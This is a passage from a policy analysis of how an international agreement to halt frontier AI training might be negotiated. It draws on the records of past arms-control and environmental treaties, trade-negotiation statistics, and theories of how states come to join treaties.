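| US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement, 1990 | 2 | 4 years | 8 months, without the details of inspection | Never | Not open to others |
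| Copenhagen Accord, 2009 | 5 | 2 years | 1 day | Not a treaty | Seven objectors, nearly all for a year or less |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 46, led by the United States and the EEC | 3 years | 9 months | 15 months | China, South Korea and India, 4 to 5 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1992 | About 40 | 4 years | 12 years | 4½ years | Syria, 21 years; Egypt and North Korea, permanently |
| CTBT, 1996 | 38, then 61 | 55 months, then 3 years | 32 months | Never | India, Pakistan and North Korea; the United States and China signed but have not ratified |
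| Paris Agreement, 2015 | About 195 | 2 years | 4 years | 11 months | Nicaragua, 2 years; the United States has left twice |
| TPNW, 2017 | Over 120 | None | 3 months | 3½ years | All nine nuclear-armed states, permanently |

The column on earlier talks counts talks on the same subject that ended without an agreement, regardless of who took part. For chemical weapons, these were US–Soviet talks between 1976 and 1980. For the ozone layer, they were the negotiations that produced only a general convention in 1985, with no limits on CFCs.

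Small groups look much faster than open negotiations when time is measured from the start of the talks that succeeded. Their median time to a text is eight months, compared with 32 for open negotiations. Including earlier failed talks raises the medians to 55 and 72 months, so open negotiations take about 1.3 times as long rather than four times. A few governments can finish a text quickly once they all want one, but they may take years to reach that point.

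The choice of starting date matters most for the test bans. If the count starts in October 1958, the three powers took almost five years instead of ten days, and they got only a partial ban. They tried again for a comprehensive ban from 1977 to 1980 and failed. The Conference on Disarmament is the only body that has finished negotiating a comprehensive ban, though it had the advantage of starting after the Cold War.

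Small groups have no clear advantage in bringing agreements into force either. The 1963 treaty took effect in eleven weeks, but the US–Soviet chemical weapons agreement never did. The Paris Agreement, which nearly every government helped write, took effect faster than the NPT.

### What ten chosen cases can show

Ten cases are too few for statistics, and they are not a random sample. They are well-known agreements, so talks that produced no text appear only as earlier failures. For example, the Conference on Disarmament agreed in 1995 to negotiate a ban on producing nuclear material for weapons, and it still has no text. Including more cases like that would make open negotiations look slower, and including every abandoned US–Soviet proposal would make bilateral ones look slower too.

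The great powers also chose when to negotiate alone, and they tended to do so when a subject mainly concerned their own weapons and they already agreed on much of it. Some of the speed in the table therefore comes from that prior agreement and would have occurred even with more states negotiating. Earlier cases also influenced later ones. After the CTBT was held up by its requirement that 44 specific states ratify it, the 2017 nuclear ban required ratification by any 50 states.

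The cases can still refute sweeping claims, such as that two powers always finish what they start or that outsiders never join, and show how a particular clause worked. But they can't be used to estimate how likely other states would be to join a US–China agreement on AI.

### Two vetoes and forty-four

A simple calculation explains why negotiators worry about the number of states that can block a treaty. Suppose the treaty needs the consent of *n* states, each state agrees with probability *p*, and the decisions are independent. The probability *P* that all of them agree is

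*P* = *p*ⁿ

If *p*, the probability that each state agrees, is 0.95, two states both agree with probability 0.90. The probability that 44 states, the number on the CTBT's list, all agree is about 0.10. To reach 0.90 with 44 states, each would have to agree with probability 0.998.

But governments don't decide independently. Pakistan would not sign the CTBT without India, and Russia withdrew its ratification to match the American position. When decisions are linked like this, unanimous consent is more likely than the formula suggests. If the 44 states formed ten blocs that each decided as one, the probability would rise from 0.10 to 0.60. But one refusal then brings others with it. If each state had a 0.95 chance of ratifying, about two of the 44 would be expected to refuse. Nine ratifications are missing, and most of those nine states have a rival or a partner among the other eight.

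The probability also differs between states, and giving a state a veto can change it. A government that knows the treaty can't take effect without its ratification can ask for more in return. India had little interest in the test ban anyway, but requiring its ratification made it more hostile.

Reducing the number of vetoes helps much less when the most reluctant governments hold the remaining ones. If the United States and China would each accept a halt agreement with probability 0.3 (an invented number), and decided independently, both would accept with probability 0.09. That is slightly lower than the probability that 44 states would all accept if each did so independently with probability 0.95. The two decisions are surely linked, since neither government would halt alone, so the joint probability could be as high as 0.3.

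The number of states that can block a halt agreement from taking effect can also differ from the number that negotiate it. All states could write an agreement that takes effect once the United States and China ratify it, or two powers could write one that requires forty others to join first.

### How much longer large groups take

Trade agreements provide a much larger sample than arms control. Moser and Rose (2012), in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009. They searched news reports for when governments announced that talks would begin and when they announced a deal. The gap averaged 28 months.

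A Cox proportional hazards model, a standard method for studying how long something takes to happen, estimates how each factor raises or lowers the rate at which unfinished talks reach a deal. The coefficient on the natural logarithm of the number of members was −0.642 (standard error 0.13). Doubling the membership therefore multiplies the rate by 2 to the power −0.642, or 0.64, so at any given point, talks among four countries are about a third less likely to finish soon than talks between two.

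The table applies that estimate to groups of different sizes. The last column assumes the rate stays constant over time, which the original model does not require.

| Negotiating states | Rate of finishing, compared with two states | Expected length, compared with two states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| 38 | 0.15 | 6.6 |
| 193 | 0.05 | 19 |

The last two rows are only rough estimates. For 38 states, the standard error alone allows an expected length from about three to 14 times that for two, and a group of 193 is far outside the range that evidence from regional trade deals can cover. The estimate for small coalitions is more useful. Going from two states to five adds about 80% to the expected length, which might be worth accepting if the extra three were important suppliers.

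Moser and Rose also tested whether bilateral talks have an advantage beyond having fewer members. After controlling for the number of members, they found that the extra effect of being bilateral was small and very imprecisely estimated. So there is no sign that adding a third state harms talks beyond the effect of having one more member. Other things being equal, countries from different regions finished talks at about half the rate of neighbours, a disadvantage that would apply to the United States and China as well as to a larger group.

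The data include only agreements that governments signed, so failed talks are missing here too. This could bias the result in either direction, because large talks may collapse more often as they drag on, but a single refusal always ends bilateral talks. The length of the world trade rounds listed in the same paper doesn't perfectly follow group size either. Thirty-eight governments finished the Torquay round in seven months, while 26 took 22 months to finish the Dillon Round a decade later. The Uruguay Round, with 123 participants, took 91 months, but it also covered much more than tariffs.

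Trade is also an imperfect guide because negotiators may set different tariffs for each pair of countries, and 38 countries make 703 pairs. A halt could apply one training limit to everyone, so adding members should take less time, at least for that article, though inspections would be harder. *On the Path to Trade Liberalisation*, another statistical study, links deeper agreements with longer negotiations and slower ratification, and finds longer talks where governments face more political constraints at home. A halt agreement would be very deep, and the US Senate is a considerable constraint, so even talks between two states could take years.

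### Starting with the most committed states

Speed is one reason to begin with a small group. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that such a start can also produce deeper cooperation, meaning that members do much more than they would have done anyway. They studied the standards for admission, the order in which members join and how quickly they do so, whereas other scholars had mostly studied why states want multilateral agreements.

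In an invented example, five states want to cut a pollutant by 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10%. If all five write a treaty under a consensus rule, the least ambitious can hold the cut to 10%. If the first three start alone, the least ambitious of them can hold it only to 30%. The other two may join later, but they have to accept the 30% cut, and the same consensus rule prevents them from weakening it after joining. If both join, the treaty has the same five members and a cut three times as large.

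This works only if the last two states would rather join at 30% than stay outside. The founders may need to offer them money or threaten to restrict their trade, as the ozone treaty's parties did. That treaty fits the argument fairly well, because its founders tightened their limits over time and brought in China and India without returning to a weaker target.

The 1963 test ban is a poor fit for the idea that a small start leads to deeper cooperation. Its three founders wrote a shallow treaty, and the American and British vetoes stopped other members from deepening it in 1991. A veto that keeps reluctant newcomers from weakening a treaty can also keep ambitious ones from strengthening it. Whether cooperation deepens therefore depends on which states start it.

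The argument for starting with the states most committed to a halt is a problem for the bilateral-first route, because those states are not the United States and China. Governments with no frontier developers could probably write a stricter text now. It would resemble the 2017 nuclear ban, which has strict terms but which no nuclear-armed state has joined. An AI halt needs founders that are both willing and capable, and the two most capable states are currently unwilling.

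### Joining because staying out has become worse

In *Ruling the World*, the political scientist Lloyd Gruber (2000) argues that some states join an arrangement that leaves them worse off than before it existed. They join because its founders can go ahead without them, which removes the option of keeping things as they were. Gruber calls this "go-it-alone power". The argument gives a reason to doubt that the number of states that join a treaty measures its legitimacy, as is often assumed.

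Suppose a third country values the original situation at 0. Two larger countries then make an agreement, which the third country values at −10 if it stays outside and −4 if it joins. It will join voluntarily, even though it would have preferred no agreement at all.

Gruber's main examples are European monetary union and the North American Free Trade Agreement. In an earlier paper, *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), he argues that the Mexican and Canadian governments "genuinely, and intensely, disliked" the arrangement but joined because they feared being left behind, not because anyone had bullied them. Rosecrance, in *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, credits Gruber with new insights into why states join such institutions, but disagrees with his explanation of why institutions have become stronger and more numerous.

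The ozone treaty is a mild example of this. South Korea joined partly to protect its exports, despite the cost of replacing CFCs. It also benefited from a healthier ozone layer, so it may not have been worse off. The NPT is closer to what Gruber describes. Many governments disliked its two classes of members but preferred it to a world in which their neighbours built bombs and they had no say. Their later support for the 2017 ban on nuclear weapons suggests that they still objected to the two classes after joining.

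In an AI halt, go-it-alone power would work best on the states whose participation matters least. If the United States and China controlled the supply of advanced chips, a country with few of its own would lose a lot by staying outside, and the two powers could halt without it. A country that already had enough chips and engineers to catch up could demand concessions, because the two powers would gain little from halting while it continued.

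The threat also works best when there is only one group to join. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Urges Countries to Choose Sides in AI Race with China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the US government had prepared a letter to the 35 signatories of its June statement on AI, as part of an effort to make countries choose between its coalition and Beijing's framework. When there are two rival groups, a country outside both can refuse one and join the other. A joint US–Chinese agreement would remove that option, which would make the threat more effective and give smaller countries more reason to resent the agreement.

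### What brought outsiders in and what hardened them

Most capable outsiders that later joined a treaty did so because its terms or their own circumstances had changed. China and India joined the ozone treaty when other parties agreed to pay. Argentina, Brazil and South Africa joined the NPT after political changes at home had made a bomb less attractive. France and China signed the CTBT once they had finished their last series of tests. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes but later violated it.

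Better procedure made the clearest difference at Cancún, where most objectors to the Copenhagen Accord dropped their opposition. But these were mainly small emitters whose objections mattered because of the consensus rule. No case in the table shows a state giving up an important weapon or technology because negotiators treated that state more politely.

Governments grew more hostile when a treaty seemed aimed at them. China had good evidence that it was a target in 1963, as did India in 1996. The NPT's fixed cutoff date had a more lasting effect, since India, Pakistan and Israel could join only by disarming. Rivalries, such as those between Pakistan and India and between Egypt and Israel, added to the resistance. An AI agreement could meet similar resistance if it named the states that had to join, or permanently divided countries by the AI systems they had trained before a certain date.

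Joining also took a long time. Of the capable outsiders in the table that joined a treaty already in force, China was the quickest, accepting the ozone agreement two and a half years after it took effect. Scher and colleagues think a US–China halt might last a couple of years before another developer caught up, so recruitment during an active halt would probably be too slow. Recruitment could start earlier under a standby agreement, although a state might reasonably wait to see whether anybody ever activated it.

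If a holdout did catch up, some parties would want to leave. Finke expects that they might invoke Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in rare cases allows a state to withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke's likely example of such a change is a holdout gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the parties. The argument would be weak, because the article covers changes that the parties did not foresee, and everyone who has drafted an AI halt has foreseen this one. Drafters should specify what happens if a holdout catches up, so that the first party to panic does not decide it for the others.

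### Mixed sequences for an AI halt

The drafters can differ from article to article, and outsiders can have a role before they have a vote. Three combinations seem worth considering for a halt agreement, and negotiators could use all three together.

#### A two-power core, drafted for accession

The United States and China would write the articles on the training limit, activation and inspections. From the first draft, they would also specify how other states could join and when those states would gain a collective vote on changing the limit. The treaty would take effect once both powers had ratified it, so no third state could delay it. It would copy the ozone treaty's exemption for non-members that comply with its rules, which is intended here to cover Taiwan.

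An accession clause, which the INF Treaty and the MIRI draft both lack, would be easy to add. Promising later members a vote is a bigger concession, because the founders would give up control of a text meant to protect national security. They could make this easier to accept by letting new members vote to tighten the limit but not to loosen it.

The main weakness of this sequence is that it can't begin until both presidents want it, and Trump's position changes too quickly to plan a negotiation around. On 2 October 2026, a week after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported his refusal and a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. By November, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Trump was calling for cooperation again.

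Officials or outside experts could still prepare a text while the politics are unfavourable, as the Americans and British did with their 1962 test-ban draft. But a draft from one side reflects that side's assumptions, so this one would not save much time unless Chinese experts helped write it.

#### Early consultation of the chip suppliers

While the two powers negotiated, they would consult the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan about the articles on chip exports and tracking. These four suppliers would not have a veto or see the rest of the draft. This could avoid the kind of delay that objections from American allies caused in the NPT talks.

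The suppliers' companies also have records the two powers need, showing how many chips and machines they have shipped and to whom. Inspectors would want those records long before a halt. So this sequence could make it possible to activate a halt sooner, even if it delayed the text by a few weeks.

Beijing has an obvious reason to object, since most of the suppliers are American allies. On 15 November 2026, the United States and nine other countries, including Japan and South Korea, signed a declaration in San Francisco as part of Pax Silica. They agreed to treat the protection of critical technology supply chains as "a shared endeavour", in the words of Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026). The Chinese Foreign Ministry responded the next day that countries should not form closed, exclusive groups in AI, according to iFeng's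 *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026). Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, also appears critical, judging by the title of its article *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

China could therefore see consultations with the suppliers as talks with the other side's coalition, and ask to bring in partners of its own. The group would then grow from six to ten or more, losing some of the advantage of a small negotiation. To address this, Washington and Beijing could agree on a list of questions and put them to each supplier together. The suppliers are less united than China's complaint implies. iFeng notes that the declaration contains no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export limits, and that some EU members worry about their freedom to set their own technology policy. The Netherlands was not among the first ten signatories,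 though it was expected to sign within days.

Plans for an export ban could also leak during consultation, and a government that learned of them could buy chips before the ban began. The two powers could reduce this risk by freezing large new shipments while they talked, but chip companies would fight hard against a freeze.

#### Parallel endorsement at the United Nations

The two powers could show the UN General Assembly a draft, ask for comments by a fixed date, and later seek a resolution commending the final text. They would keep control of the wording. The Assembly decides by vote, so no single government could block the resolution, and the treaty could take effect even if the resolution failed.

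The best time to publish a draft is probably when the founders have agreed on its main structure but can still change parts that others care about. The superpowers did roughly this with the NPT, and other governments used the chance to obtain review conferences and a limited first term. At Copenhagen, by contrast, delegates had an hour to consider the text.

It is hard to give the Assembly influence while keeping the founders in control. If the founders refuse all serious changes, other governments will see that the consultation is a formality. If the founders accept such changes, the talks could grow to cover everything developing countries want from AI, such as computing power and money. The US government might refuse to take part, given Trump's opposition to global AI rules. Losing a vote would do more harm than never asking for one. The American and Soviet governments had to make late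 changes to the NPT because they were short of votes.

The founders could limit this risk by consulting the Assembly only on the articles covering access to existing models, help with computing power, and the voting rights of later members. These are the articles most governments would care about, and changing them would not weaken the halt. The states that had to stop training would still decide the training limit and the rules for activation. Some governments would call that unfair, with reason, but they would have had a chance to change other parts of the draft.
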